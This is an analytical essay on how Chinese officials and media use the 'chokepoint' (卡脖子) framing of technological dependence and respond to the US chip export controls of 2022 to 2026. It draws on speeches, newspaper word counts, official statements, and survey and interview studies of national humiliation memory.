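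The formula implies a seller who might refuse, but Xi did not say which country he had in mind. He was much more specific about China's own problems, saying that industry neglected basic research, laboratories rarely turned results into products, and the state scattered and duplicated its funding. He complained of "many projects, many hats, and many plaques", meaning that researchers accumulated grants and titles. More than 110 of the 143 reforms that the leadership had ordered in 2015 were complete, but he still thought the research system was inefficient.

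In the speech, Xi told his audience that China was closer than ever to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", a slogan that implies an earlier fall. He also described the new technological revolution as an opportunity that might not last. But in the passage on buying core technologies, he appealed to recent "practice" and did not mention foreign invasion.

### Huawei and the spread of the phrase

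In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule against the company's foreign-made chips. Chinese commentators wrote openly about American motives. On 29 May 2019 *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper, quoted an official at the Central Party School who thought Washington's strategic intention was clearly to hold back Chinese high technology.

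*Economic Information News* blamed Chinese thinking as well as American policy. It rejected the belief that a country in a globalised world need not master every key technology, and the old policy of offering foreign companies access to the Chinese market in return for know-how. Tan and colleagues, who quote both articles, note that China passed an export control law and three anti-sanctions measures in 2020 and 2021. They take the speed of this legislation as a sign that the American action had surprised Beijing.

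In 2019 the Party's Central Committee formally adopted a "new-style whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制) for technology. Naughton and colleagues explain that the original system applied to a few top priorities, such as nuclear weapons and missiles. The new one uses contracts, supply agreements and rewards to direct companies and laboratories in the civilian economy, so it can cover many more projects. *Study Times* described the new system that year as a way to deal with chokepoints.

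Official documents also applied "chokepoint" to more and more fields, as these examples from Tan and colleagues show:

| Date | Issuing body | Field |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Party group of the science ministry | Industrial technology |
| November 2018 | Party group of the natural resources ministry | Deep-sea and deep-earth exploration |
| December 2018 | State Council | Farm machinery |
| December 2019 | State Council General Office | Research in special development zones |
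| March 2021 | National People's Congress | The national budget |
| December 2021 | Standing Committee of the Congress | Seeds and other genetic material |

The American measures against ZTE and Huawei concerned telecoms equipment and chips. By the end of 2018 Chinese officials were also using the phrase for farm machinery, so it had become a general term for technological dependence.

### One week in September 2020

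Xi used 卡脖子 himself in a talk to scientists on 11 September 2020. He said the root of many "neck-choking" problems was that basic theoretical research had not kept up and China had not worked out the underlying science. He again said others controlled some key core technologies. He also listed seeds and oil as weaknesses, because many seeds came from abroad and China imported more than 70 per cent of its oil. He wanted institutions to stop judging scientists only by their papers, job titles, degrees and prizes.

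As part of the background, Xi cited rising "unilateralism" and "protectionism", and argued that the more China faced "blockade and suppression" (封锁打压), the less it should isolate itself. He again used "Two Bombs, One Satellite" as a historical example, crediting it to outstanding scientists and strong organisation. The talk does not mention the century of humiliation or the slogan about backwardness.

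Five days later, at a government press conference, Bai Chunli gave the United States a much larger role. He said his academy had turned the American "stranglehold list", as the Indian research group CCAS India translated it, into a list of its own research tasks. The South China Morning Post's *US technology embargo list gives China a blueprint for home-grown innovation* makes clear that he meant the technologies Washington embargoed or controlled, not the 35 in the newspaper's series. The two lists overlapped. Two of his three examples, lithography machines and bearing steel, had been in the series, but aircraft tyres had not. Calling the list American was also imprecise, since the best lithography machines were Dutch.

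The academy had more than 100 affiliated institutes, and its 2019 budget included over 53 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) of government funding. Bai said it had set up task forces whose members took a "warrior's oath" to master core technologies, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Science Academy Vows to Counter Tech Decoupling With U.S* (2020). He was partly presenting an existing programme as a response to Washington. The academy had already started projects on chips, software and bearing steel in 2019, and the pledge was part of a wider plan dating from 2014.

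The Chinese Academy of Sciences gave foreign readers a milder version in its English report, *CAS Actively Integrates into Global Innovation Network* (2020), which opens with information sharing and international cooperation. *Breaking the bottleneck priority for scientific research and innovation* (2020), China Daily's English version of a *Beijing News* comment, blamed both the United States, which it accused of trying to hold China "by the throat", and China's own late start in semiconductor research. Neither Caixin nor the South China Morning Post reports Bai referring to the century of humiliation.

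### The 14th Five-Year Plan and later uses

China's 14th five-year plan set the country's economic priorities for 2021 to 2025. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, it codified the policy on "key core technologies", and ministries and provinces then began to publish lists of projects they had funded under it. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, used the more colourful phrase in its budget resolution of March 2021, which called for funds with a particular focus on "chokepoint" technologies.

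Xi also connected technology with security differently when he presented this plan in 2020. He had linked the two only once when presenting the previous plan in 2015. Now he called security "a prerequisite for development" and spoke of shocks from a changing external environment. On 28 May 2021, Xi (2021) opened another speech to scientists with a historical survey, this time of the Party's own science policies since the revolution.

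The phrase and the older historical lesson do appear together in a study handbook for officials that the office of the Party's National Security Commission issued in April 2022. Its chapter on technology states that backwardness in technology was one of the roots of China's being "backward and beaten" (落后挨打) in modern times, much as Xi had said in 2014. The chapter also calls for faster progress on "neck-choking" technologies, from chips and industrial software to crop seeds, and blames weak basic research for the problem. But the handbook uses the history to explain why technology matters, and does not compare American controls with the old treaties.

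In early 2023, a few months after the United States greatly expanded its chip controls, Xi told the Politburo to solve the problem of "foreign neck-choking" (外国"卡脖子"问题). The word "foreign" removed most of the ambiguity about whether anyone was doing the choking. The broader practice of listing weaknesses also continued. In July 2025 the China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, published 30 pressing scientific questions, engineering challenges and industrial bottlenecks, the eighth such list since 2018, according to Xinhua's *China releases list of key science, engineering challenges amid tech push* (2025).

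### A count of words in 482,220 newspaper articles

Quotations show that a phrase was in use, but they are poor evidence of how common it was. Yeling Tan of Oxford University and three US-based political scientists counted words instead. From a database of more than 650 Chinese newspapers, they took articles published between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology" in the title. They excluded newspapers that the database did not cover for the whole period, and articles that mentioned vaccines or the coronavirus. The abstract gives a total of over half a million articles, and the main set contains 482,220.

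A research assistant read science and technology articles in *People's Daily* and picked out notable terms, which Tan and colleagues grouped into themes. They put "information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty" under technology security; "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research" and "technological independence and strengthening" under decoupling; and "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" under openness. They then measured how common each theme was each month.

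They describe the results as changes in "sentiment", but the method does not measure an article's attitude. An article arguing that people exaggerate chokepoints would still count towards the decoupling theme. Xi's September 2020 talk contains both 卡脖子 and "international cooperation", so it would count towards both decoupling and openness. Some of the rise may also reflect editors repeating the Party's latest slogans, although this matters less if the aim is to measure what the Party wants its officials to hear.

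The first large change came after newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, in June 2013. The documents showed how American technology companies helped the agency spy abroad. Chinese articles about technology security increased sharply and remained more common than before. In February 2014 the leadership set up a high-level group on network security under Xi, and an industry ministry official later linked its creation to Snowden's disclosures.

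Coverage of decoupling began to rise in April 2018, the month of the ZTE order, and peaked again when Washington listed Huawei. Mentions of a "whole-of-nation system" surged from the middle of 2018, while the language of openness levelled off and then declined. Before 2018, mostly security newspapers wrote about decoupling, and only occasionally. Afterwards, general, economic and industry papers covered it too. *Science and Technology Daily*, which ran the series on the 35 technologies, wrote far more about international cooperation than about decoupling before the restrictions, but afterwards its articles sometimes gave decoupling more space.

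Tan and her co-authors attribute the shifts to "knowledge shocks", unexpected events that reveal how risky a dependence is. Chinese ministries had long disagreed about foreign technology. The commerce and foreign ministries tended to favour openness, while the military and the main planning agency worried more about security. A shock gave the leadership a shared example it could use to bring them into line. Tan and her co-authors also found that from 2018 more laws and policies from the Party's Central Committee, the legislature and the State Council contained "chokepoint" or "whole-of-nation system", which suggests that the change went beyond newspaper rhetoric.

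The timing counts against some other explanations. Newspaper language did not change at once when Xi took power in late 2012, and the balance of power between China and the United States did not shift suddenly in April 2018. The paper applies the same reasoning to lasting cultural patterns, but accepts that Xi's talk of national rejuvenation affected how China responded.

None of the study's keywords concerns humiliation, so its graphs cannot show whether references to the century of humiliation became more or less common. Selecting articles by title also excludes any patriotic editorial whose headline mentioned only Huawei or the trade war. Because the state controls these newspapers, the counts measure official messages and are weak evidence of what readers or leaders privately felt.

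The study's findings limit how much the memory of humiliation can explain. Schools had taught that memory since the early 1990s, so it cannot by itself account for a jump in one particular month. It might still have made the reaction stronger, or made it easier to win support for self-reliance. The study mentions that Snowden's disclosures alarmed Europeans too and led to new policies on data sovereignty, though Europe's alliance with Washington softened the effect. Europe has no century of humiliation of the Chinese kind, so governments evidently do not need one to distrust a supplier that can spy on them or cut them off. A direct test would count phrases such as "the backward will be beaten" in the same newspapers before and after each shock.

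### Why the term stayed loose

The government has never published a single catalogue of key core technologies. Naughton and colleagues found evidence that the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences keep overlapping internal lists, which they revise constantly. Officials have widened the criteria from "short boards", where China depends on imports, to include "long boards", where it already leads or nearly does, and fields such as artificial intelligence in which it hopes to lead. By 2023 the search for bottlenecks had turned into a general call to replace imported technology.

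Some of the vagueness is hard to avoid. Deciding whether an import is a chokepoint requires estimating what would happen if supplies stopped, and the weak point may be a material or program several steps back in production. Tan and colleagues point out that no single company or ministry knows enough to judge this for a complex technology. Officials therefore have to ask specialists, who often work for the laboratories and companies that would receive the funding.

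In *习近平论科技创新（2020年）*, a collection of his remarks on innovation, Xi recalls proposing in 2016 that the state open key core technology tasks to anyone capable of doing them. Under such a system, a gap on an official list becomes a possible contract, which gives potential contractors a reason to describe a gap as "neck-choking". *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) cites interviews in which Chinese managers and consultants said that companies often hire specialists to navigate subsidy programmes. The term's looseness also helps officials, who can extend a programme without first justifying a new category.

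There is less evidence that people relabel projects to win money. The Asymmetric reports that some Chinese industry experts consider the chokepoint idea prone to "overdiagnosis", but it names no laboratory or company that won a grant this way. Its main example predates the phrase's popularity. In 2011 the science ministry launched a project to make the steel for ballpoint-pen tips, which China imported. A state steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money, and its shares rose by almost 30 per cent. Chinese pen makers were reluctant to use the new tips, which did not suit their Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink, and China reportedly still imports 80 per cent of its supply.

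Economists who studied the project lists published under the 14th plan found that spending went mainly to sectors where Chinese companies already had an advantage or could soon gain one, according to the Center for Strategic Translation. Officials may have preferred projects that were likely to work. Whatever the reason, a technology's inclusion in a programme against foreign control is weak evidence that China was badly dependent on foreigners for it.

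## From October 2022: how Chinese officials describe the American chip controls

The American orders against ZTE and Huawei had each targeted one company. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of certain chips and chipmaking machines to the whole of China. Official Chinese statements from 2021 to November 2026 give only limited support to the frequent claim by foreign commentators that Beijing presents these controls as a new humiliation.

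### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The first of the two rules required sellers to get a licence to send China high-performance computing chips, or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the processing, this meant 16 or 14 nanometres and below, if they used the newer three-dimensional transistors. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it meant 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND storage chips, 128 layers or more.

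The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume against granting licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Americans also needed a licence to help these factories with their work. The new controls extended the foreign direct product rule to more chips made outside the United States, and to more foreign-made goods bought by 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

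The second rule dealt with inspections, in which American officials visit foreign buyers to check that they are genuine and use the goods as promised. If a host government delayed a visit for 60 days, the office would put the buyer on an "Unverified List". After a further 60-day process, the office could move the buyer to the Entity List. The office added 31 organisations to the Unverified List on the day it issued the rule.

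The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China used these chips and computers to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said more broadly that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau said at a public briefing on 13 October that its new rules reflected this approach. The goal of keeping a lead could also justify holding back civilian computing.

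The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, regarded the rules as a reversal of 25 years of policy. Its *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that earlier controls depended on who the buyer was or what the goods were for, and let China advance as long as it stayed behind. The new controls applied to the country as a whole and set its leading chip companies back by years. The Biden administration also intended to keep the thresholds fixed, so that the gap would widen as the rest of the world moved on.

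### How the controls widened, and sometimes loosened

The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, announced related controls in March 2023. That October, Washington lowered its limits for AI chips because the American designer Nvidia had modified its products to fall just under the old ones. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts four more far-reaching updates in the Biden administration's last months, beginning on 2 December 2024. One of that winter's rules, issued on 13 January 2025 and discussed in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), would have regulated AI chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

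Donald Trump's officials added their own restrictions. In April 2025 they required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In May they warned companies in any country that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law. An "Affiliates Rule" then extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026, that Washington had put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the list since 2022.

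The administration loosened other restrictions. It suspended the Affiliates Rule, let Nvidia sell the H20 again and offered to license the more powerful H200. But it attached conditions to the H200 offer, and by late February 2026 it had approved no exports of the chip. In June 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules. The same month it reportedly held off on blacklisting more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

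### American talk of choking and containment

American analysts described the controls in terms similar to the Chinese ones. Gregory Allen of CSIS titled his 2022 analysis *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He later told The Wire China, a news magazine, that he wrote "choking off" rather than "crushing" because the controls were meant to limit China's future capacity more than its existing capacity. In a 2024 NPR interview, he again said the policy "sought to choke off" China's access to AI.

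The English phrase is less violent than 卡脖子, but it makes clear that someone is stopping the supply on purpose. The law firm Covington (2022) used the other disputed word when it told clients that the rules reflected a new approach to "technology containment". Washington officially rejected that description. In 2023, the Chinese ambassador acknowledged President Biden's assurances that he did not want to stall China's economic development, then asked for actions to match them.

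Chinese state media used such material. Early in 2023 the state broadcaster CGTN published *U.S. go-for-broke techwar and illusion of containment*, a column by the Bangladesh-based writer Al Farabi that opens with Sullivan's words about maintaining as large a lead as possible. Quoting Sullivan let the columnist support a charge of containment with a statement by the American official responsible, which is better evidence of present intentions than the events of 1842.

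### Ten official texts, sorted by their wording

Chinese objections to the controls are of three kinds. The first is explicit memory, in which officials refer to the century of humiliation by mentioning the Opium Wars, the unequal treaties or what foreigners did to China in that period. The second is the language of unequal treatment, in which they accuse the United States of bullying, hegemony, containment, suppression or discrimination without mentioning those years. The third is the trade complaint, which is more technical and concerns overstretching the concept of national security, long-arm jurisdiction, the abuse of export controls or damage to supply chains.

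The table sorts ten texts by the words they contain, leaving aside what a Chinese listener might also hear in them.

| Date | Speaker or text | Explicit memory | Unequal treatment | Trade complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2021 | Yang Jiechi, senior diplomat, in Anchorage | Past suffering caused by foreigners | Suppression, encirclement, neck-choking | Overstretched security, long-arm jurisdiction |
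| 8 October 2022 | Foreign Ministry | None | Hegemony, malicious suppression | Abuse of export controls, supply chains |
| January 2023 | Foreign Ministry, on Huawei | None | Technological hegemony | Overstretched security, market principles |
| February 2023 | Foreign Ministry paper, technology chapter | None | Hegemony, suppression, blockade | Overstretched security, export restrictions |
| 6 March 2023 | Xi Jinping | None | Containment, encirclement, suppression | None |
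| 19 July 2023 | Xie Feng, ambassador to Washington | None | Unfair contest, encirclement | Opposition to trade and technology wars |
| April 2025 | Foreign Ministry video, "never kneel" | None from before 1949 | Bullying, hegemony | Defence of free trade |
| 4 June 2026 | Commerce Ministry | None | Discriminatory measures | Abuse of export controls, supply chains |
| 17 June 2026 | Foreign Ministry | None | Malicious suppression | Overstretched security, weaponised trade |
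| 12 November 2026 | Foreign Ministry | None | Discriminatory lists, suppression | Overstretched security |

All ten statements contain complaints of unequal treatment, and nine contain some kind of trade complaint. Only one mentions the period before 1949, and it was made a year and a half before the October 2022 rules. These are prominent statements, not a random sample, so the proportions are rough. Several are known abroad mainly in English versions, which can be milder than the Chinese. CSIS notes that when Xi called for "self-reliance" in a November 2018 speech, state news outlets cut the phrase from their international editions.

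In one of the first Chinese responses, on 8 October 2022, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Washington was abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", The Independent reported. She also warned of damage to supply chains and to the world's economic recovery, according to China Daily (2022). Two days later a Commerce Ministry official said that the measures hurt American exporters too, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022). On 14 October Mao also accused Washington of "bullying practices", according to China Daily's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022).

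China then filed a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization. A case there has to rest on trade rules, so the technical language is useful in a way that talk of humiliation would not be. That language may also appeal to companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea that lose sales because of American rules.

The Foreign Ministry often combines both kinds of complaint in a sentence or two. In January 2023, after reports of new restrictions on Huawei, Mao accused Washington of "over-stretching the concept of national security" and of "blatant technological hegemony". Fortune (2023), which quoted her, observed that Beijing often makes such declarations and then does nothing. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, had made the same charges to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in December 2022, telling him to stop the old tricks of "unilateral bullying" and containing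 China's development, according to *Wang Yi urges US to stop ‘containing China while calling for dialogue’* (Xin, 2022).

### The history that officials did use

In February 2023 the Foreign Ministry published a long paper on American power, with chapters on politics, war, economics, technology and culture. Its introduction, in Kekenet's bilingual *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), starts with the United States becoming the strongest country after two world wars and the Cold War, although a paper of this kind could easily have begun with the Opium Wars or the Treaty of Wangxia.

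The technology chapter of *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) takes its historical example from Japan rather than China. According to China Daily's text, Washington threatened Japan with trade penalties in the 1980s, imposed tariffs and forced it to sign a semiconductor agreement. The ministry blames the United States for the whole of the subsequent fall in Japanese companies' share of the world market, from 50 to 10 per cent. The chapter then covers Huawei, the detention of the company's finance chief in Canada, the more than 1,000 Chinese enterprises on sanctions lists, and American lobbying of the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales to China.

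Japan is a useful precedent for Chinese officials because it was a democracy and an American ally. If Washington also held back Japan's chip industry, concern about the Chinese military cannot be its only reason for holding back China's. The example fits poorly with the century of humiliation, when Japan invaded China and the United States played a smaller part. An official who wants to accuse Washington specifically has stronger examples from after 1945.

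The paper's wording spread quickly. On 2 March, Science and Technology Daily (2023) published an English article that repeated the paper's phrases about "monopoly power, suppression measures and technology restrictions" almost exactly. The newspaper's own 2018 series had put most of the blame on China.

### Xi's remark and the ambassador's swimsuit

On 6 March 2023 Xi Jinping told delegates to an annual political congress that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". He said this had brought unprecedented challenges to the country's development, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023), citing Xinhua. Spokespeople had been making similar accusations for years, but this one carried much more authority because it came from Xi. He had generally avoided criticising the United States by name in public,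 according to *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023).

The quoted sentence does not mention chips. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China* reasonably connects it to them, because Xi was urging private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant while Washington was tightening its sanctions on Chinese chipmakers. Containment and encirclement are Cold War terms. Xi uses them to accuse the United States of trying to limit a rising power, whereas the humiliation story is about strong countries preying on a weak one.

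Xie Feng, the new ambassador to Washington, made a lighter complaint that July at a conference in Aspen, Colorado. In Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Xie Feng* (2023), he says China does not shy away from competition but that the American version is unfair. He said the United States had excluded Huawei from the race, gathered allies against China, and stopped China from importing equipment for making chips smaller than 14 nanometres. He compared the equipment ban to a swimmer wearing a Speedo racing suit while making a rival wear outdated swimwear.

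In this comparison, Xie assumed two swimmers of similar ability in the same pool and asked for equal equipment. He also said that more than 1,300 Chinese organisations and people were under American sanctions, and that he wanted to say goodbye to the "Silicon Curtain" as well as the Iron Curtain. The Cold War was again the only history he mentioned.

### The ministries' statements in 2026

The three statements of 2026 are short and use mostly standard phrases. On 4 June a reporter asked the Commerce Ministry about the American move to close loopholes in the chip rules. Its spokeswoman, He Yongqian, said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and global supply chains. She called on the United States to stop "discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts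 global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

On 17 June, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to a report that the United States had decided against a new round of blacklisting. He still condemned the overstretching of national security and the use of export controls to "maliciously suppress Chinese enterprises", as quoted in China Daily's *China urges US to stop weaponizing trade and tech issues* (2026). Mao Ning had used nearly the same words about the sweeping rules of 2022, so such phrases are a poor guide to how angry Beijing is on a given day.

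On 12 November, Mao objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds" and the unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). "Discriminatory" is an ordinary term in trade law for treating one country worse than others. It may also remind some Chinese listeners of America's old laws against Chinese immigration, but nothing in the statement alludes to those laws.

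### Where the memory does appear

The clearest official link between past suffering and neck-choking comes from a meeting in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 March 2021, where Yang Jiechi, then the Party's most senior foreign-policy official, and Wang Yi met Blinken and Sullivan for the first high-level talks of the Biden presidency. In the transcript of Blinken and Sullivan's *Joint Summit Remarks* (2021), Yang's long opening statement uses the usual trade vocabulary, including long-arm jurisdiction and overstretched national security, but does not mention the century of humiliation.

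That came later, after the Americans had replied at some length in front of the press. Yang accused them of wanting to speak condescendingly to China, "from a position of strength". He asked whether the Chinese people had not suffered enough from foreign countries, and said foreigners had long been encircling China. In the Chinese text on China Agricultural University's website, the word for those who caused the suffering is 洋人 (*yangren*), an old-fashioned term for Westerners that recalls the late Qing. The interpreter's "foreign countries" loses this association. Two sentences later, Yang said history would prove that anyone who used neck-choking methods (卡脖子的办法) against China would only harm himself.

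A member of the Politburo did connect the two ideas, on camera and in a few consecutive sentences. But he named no war or treaty, and he was responding to what he considered bad manners. The American measures in dispute that week were sanctions over Hong Kong, announced the day before the Chinese delegation left, although the restrictions on Huawei were also in force. A summary the next day on the English-learning site i21st, compiled from Xinhua and state television, included his lines about the position of strength and neck-choking but left out the one about suffering.

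A Foreign Ministry video of April 2025 comes closer to the imagery of humiliation. "Kneeling only invites more bullying", its English narrator says, and China "won't kneel down". The video responded to Trump's tariffs, which had reached 145 per cent on Chinese goods, not to the chip controls. According to *China sends stern video message to Trump on trade war* (Goldman, 2025), its examples of countries and companies that gave in are Toshiba, the French engineering company Alstom, and Japan, with its decades of weak growth.

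The video's example from China's own past is the Korean War. According to Arise TV, a Nigerian broadcaster, a line about imperialists being "always arrogant" is followed by pictures of the 1953 armistice signing. Official Chinese histories treat the war as a victory over the United States, so the video recalls a time when China fought back. Wang Yi said that week that Trump's trade strategy meant a return of "the law of the jungle", a comment closer to the reasoning behind "the backward will be beaten".

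In *Why China's 'Never Kneel Down' video fails to change US trade war*, a South China Morning Post column, Siow judges that the video's nationalism suited a Chinese audience but would probably not influence foreigners. State media commentaries on the chip controls written for foreigners can be just as heated without invoking the century of humiliation. *U.S. chip bullying*, a May 2025 CGTN commentary by Liu, a Beijing economist, describes a "siege" and an attempt to strangle Chinese industries in their infancy. Liu attributes the controls to American fear of losing technological dominance and a wish for leverage in tariff talks, and does not mention the years before 1949.

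Chinese officials present the chip controls as bullying and containment, and ask for fair treatment. The claim that Beijing presents them as a new humiliation is therefore too strong. One reason officials don't use the humiliation story may be that it depicts China as helpless, while they insist that the controls will fail and backfire on the United States. A Chinese audience may still hear that story in words such as "bullying" and "kneel", but only evidence from the audience could show whether it does.

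### The military argument and the Chinese reply

The United States answers the charge of containment by saying that China's armed forces benefit from the chips. The October 2022 rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, refers to China's "military-civil fusion", a strategy of using civilian technology and industry to strengthen the military. If a civilian laboratory may pass its results to the army, licensing sales according to the buyer's identity offers little protection, which is an argument for controlling sales to the whole country. The rule on delayed inspections has a similar basis, since American officials cannot confirm that a chip's use is harmless if they are not allowed to check.

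Chinese officials and commentators reply that security is a pretext. In its 2023 paper, the Foreign Ministry accuses Washington of fabricating excuses to clamp down on competitive Chinese firms. In *Targeting China's advanced chips is another step in the wrong direction*, a June 2025 CGTN commentary, Mei objects to the use of national security as a "catch-all excuse" and adds that technology would become a zero-sum contest if every country followed the same logic. Xie Feng answered in Aspen that the United States had banned Huawei even though the company had offered to sign an agreement promising no back doors (hidden ways into its equipment). That offer addresses the fear of Chinese spying through telecoms networks, but not the question of what the Chinese military might do with American chips.

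Triolo, an American critic who advises companies on China and technology policy, makes the case in more detail. He argues that every military draws on civilian technology and that American AI companies work openly with the US military. Writing in early 2026, he saw no evidence that an advanced generative AI model had given any military a decisive new capability. He also disputes the thresholds, because the leading manufacturers were already making chips at 7 and 5 nanometres by October 2022. In his view, a limit of 16 or 14 nanometres therefore covered much that the industry no longer considered advanced.

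Supporters of the controls answer that they are a precaution. They argue that advanced computing may shape the future military balance, and that it would be too late to withhold the chips once there was proof of a decisive weapon. This is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to limit, because almost any powerful computer could have a military use one day. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is also hard to limit. The Chinese complaint that the controls are too broad can therefore be fair even if the American military concern is sincere.

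Chinese spokespeople seldom discuss the chips' military uses. On 12 November 2026, Mao Ning was asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university known for aerospace and defence research, had obtained several Nvidia H200 chips despite the American controls. She said she was not aware of the specific situation.

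## What interviews, surveys and experiments show about humiliation memory and sanctions

Chinese officials seldom mention the Opium War when they object to chip controls, but some engineering students do. In the spring of 2023 Christina Knight, then a master's student, asked engineering students at Tsinghua University in Beijing about American technology sanctions. Many said the measures against Huawei and SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of processor chips, reminded them of old injustices such as the First Opium War. *What Do Chinese University Students Think About U.S.-China Tech Competition?* (Knight, 2023) quotes a doctoral student in mechanical engineering who found the situation "like the Japanese invasion of China in some ways".

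People outside government also invoke the memory of humiliation. It is harder to tell whether the memory changes what they think about sanctions or whether they only use it to express anger they would feel anyway.

### What the Tsinghua students said

Tsinghua's own history is tied to the century of humiliation, because the Qing court founded it in 1911 with money the United States had returned from the indemnity China paid after the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners. One interviewee, an electrical engineering student whom Knight calls Xinyi, quoted the slogan about backwardness and another, "Never forget national humiliation". She believed better technology was the surest way to keep other countries from making China suffer again. A computer science student had switched from acting to artificial intelligence because he considered the sanctions a national crisis.

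In an article that Domino Theory republished, apparently based on the same fieldwork, Knight mentions talking with over 60 engineers on the campus. She does not explain how she chose them, or whether she or the students raised the subject of history. She warns that they do not represent Tsinghua, let alone Chinese engineers in general. She usually reports that "many" or "multiple" students held a view, without indicating the proportion.

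None of the students Knight quotes rejects the comparison with the past, but they disagree about how far it should guide their own lives. When she asked whether they would choose a job that helped national technology or one that paid well, many chose the well-paid job. One said he would probably take $150,000 in the United States over $50,000 in China. Xinyi's priorities were a house, a car and an escape from *neijuan*, the exhausting competition of Chinese working life.

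Some of the students had gained from the sanctions. Entry-level salaries in the chip industry had doubled since 2018. A student at Tsinghua's chip school, which opened in 2020, said the main effect of the sanctions had been to raise the salary he expected. Another said he would feel differently if he ran Huawei. One student expected China to have a complete supply chain of its own within two or three years, while another thought its chip industry needed at least 50 years to catch up.

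### Online comments and working life

On 15 May 2020, when Washington announced new restrictions on Huawei, a user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer website popular with young Chinese, asked what others thought. The page drew more than 25 million views, and those who answered had no foreign interviewer to impress. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* analyses the 327 answers that had received at least ten likes by March 2021. In 53 per cent of them, the writers said the restrictions' real purpose was to slow China's high-tech industry. In 62 per cent they called the United States hegemonic or expressed similar anger, and in 56 per cent they wanted China to sanction American companies in return.

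The users often mentioned humiliation, mostly in reference to two recent events, the Belgrade embassy bombing and the spy-plane collision. They also quoted Mao on American arrogance 37 times. In one of the most popular answers, with over 42,000 likes, a user pointed out that Japan and Germany had protected Toyota and Mercedes-Benz even after losing a world war, and asked how China could talk of national rejuvenation if it could not protect one company.

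The researchers attribute some of this anger to school lessons about the century of humiliation. This is plausible, but they do not count references to events before 1949, and their examples suggest that more recent American actions came to mind more easily. The sample is also skewed towards popular opinions that the website did not remove, and 56 of the 327 answers came from people who said they had a stake in Huawei.

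Other people learn about technological dependence at work. The anthropologist Jun Zhang, writing for 360info, describes Lu, a lawyer in the southern manufacturing city of Foshan, whose clients made clothes, toys and appliances with little or no technology of their own. Shao, an engineer who sold European machinery to Chinese factories, saw that even makers of solar batteries and computer chips mostly assembled products, while foreigners held the key technologies. Both understood that most of the profit went abroad as a result. Zhang thinks the official history gives such people a way to describe what they see every day. If so, memory and economic experience reinforce each other, and an interviewer will find it hard to separate them.

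### The experiments on territorial disputes

A survey experiment can separate them better. Researchers give a piece of information only to randomly chosen respondents, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the information.

The political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two such experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents then judged how well their government had handled its territorial and maritime disputes. They disapproved more strongly of inaction if leaders had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when respondents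 read that restraint now would bring success later, or when the text emphasised a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers.

Reminders of past injustice can therefore change what people in China think of their own government. Citizens may rally behind Beijing without becoming any more suspicious of the foreign country in the dispute.

Islands are also closer than chips to what China lost in the century of humiliation. Foreign powers took territory then, and one of them, Japan, is a rival claimant in the East China Sea today. Only one state can hold an island, and a state can send troops to take one. A Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may find a substitute, smuggle the chip in or wait for the rules to change, and its Chinese competitors may profit from the shortage. Memory of the humiliation may matter less in a dispute with so many possible outcomes.

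Citizens also have reasons other than history to want their government to be firm in a dispute. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found substantial disapproval of the government when it made a threat and did not carry it out. Respondents worried about China's international reputation.

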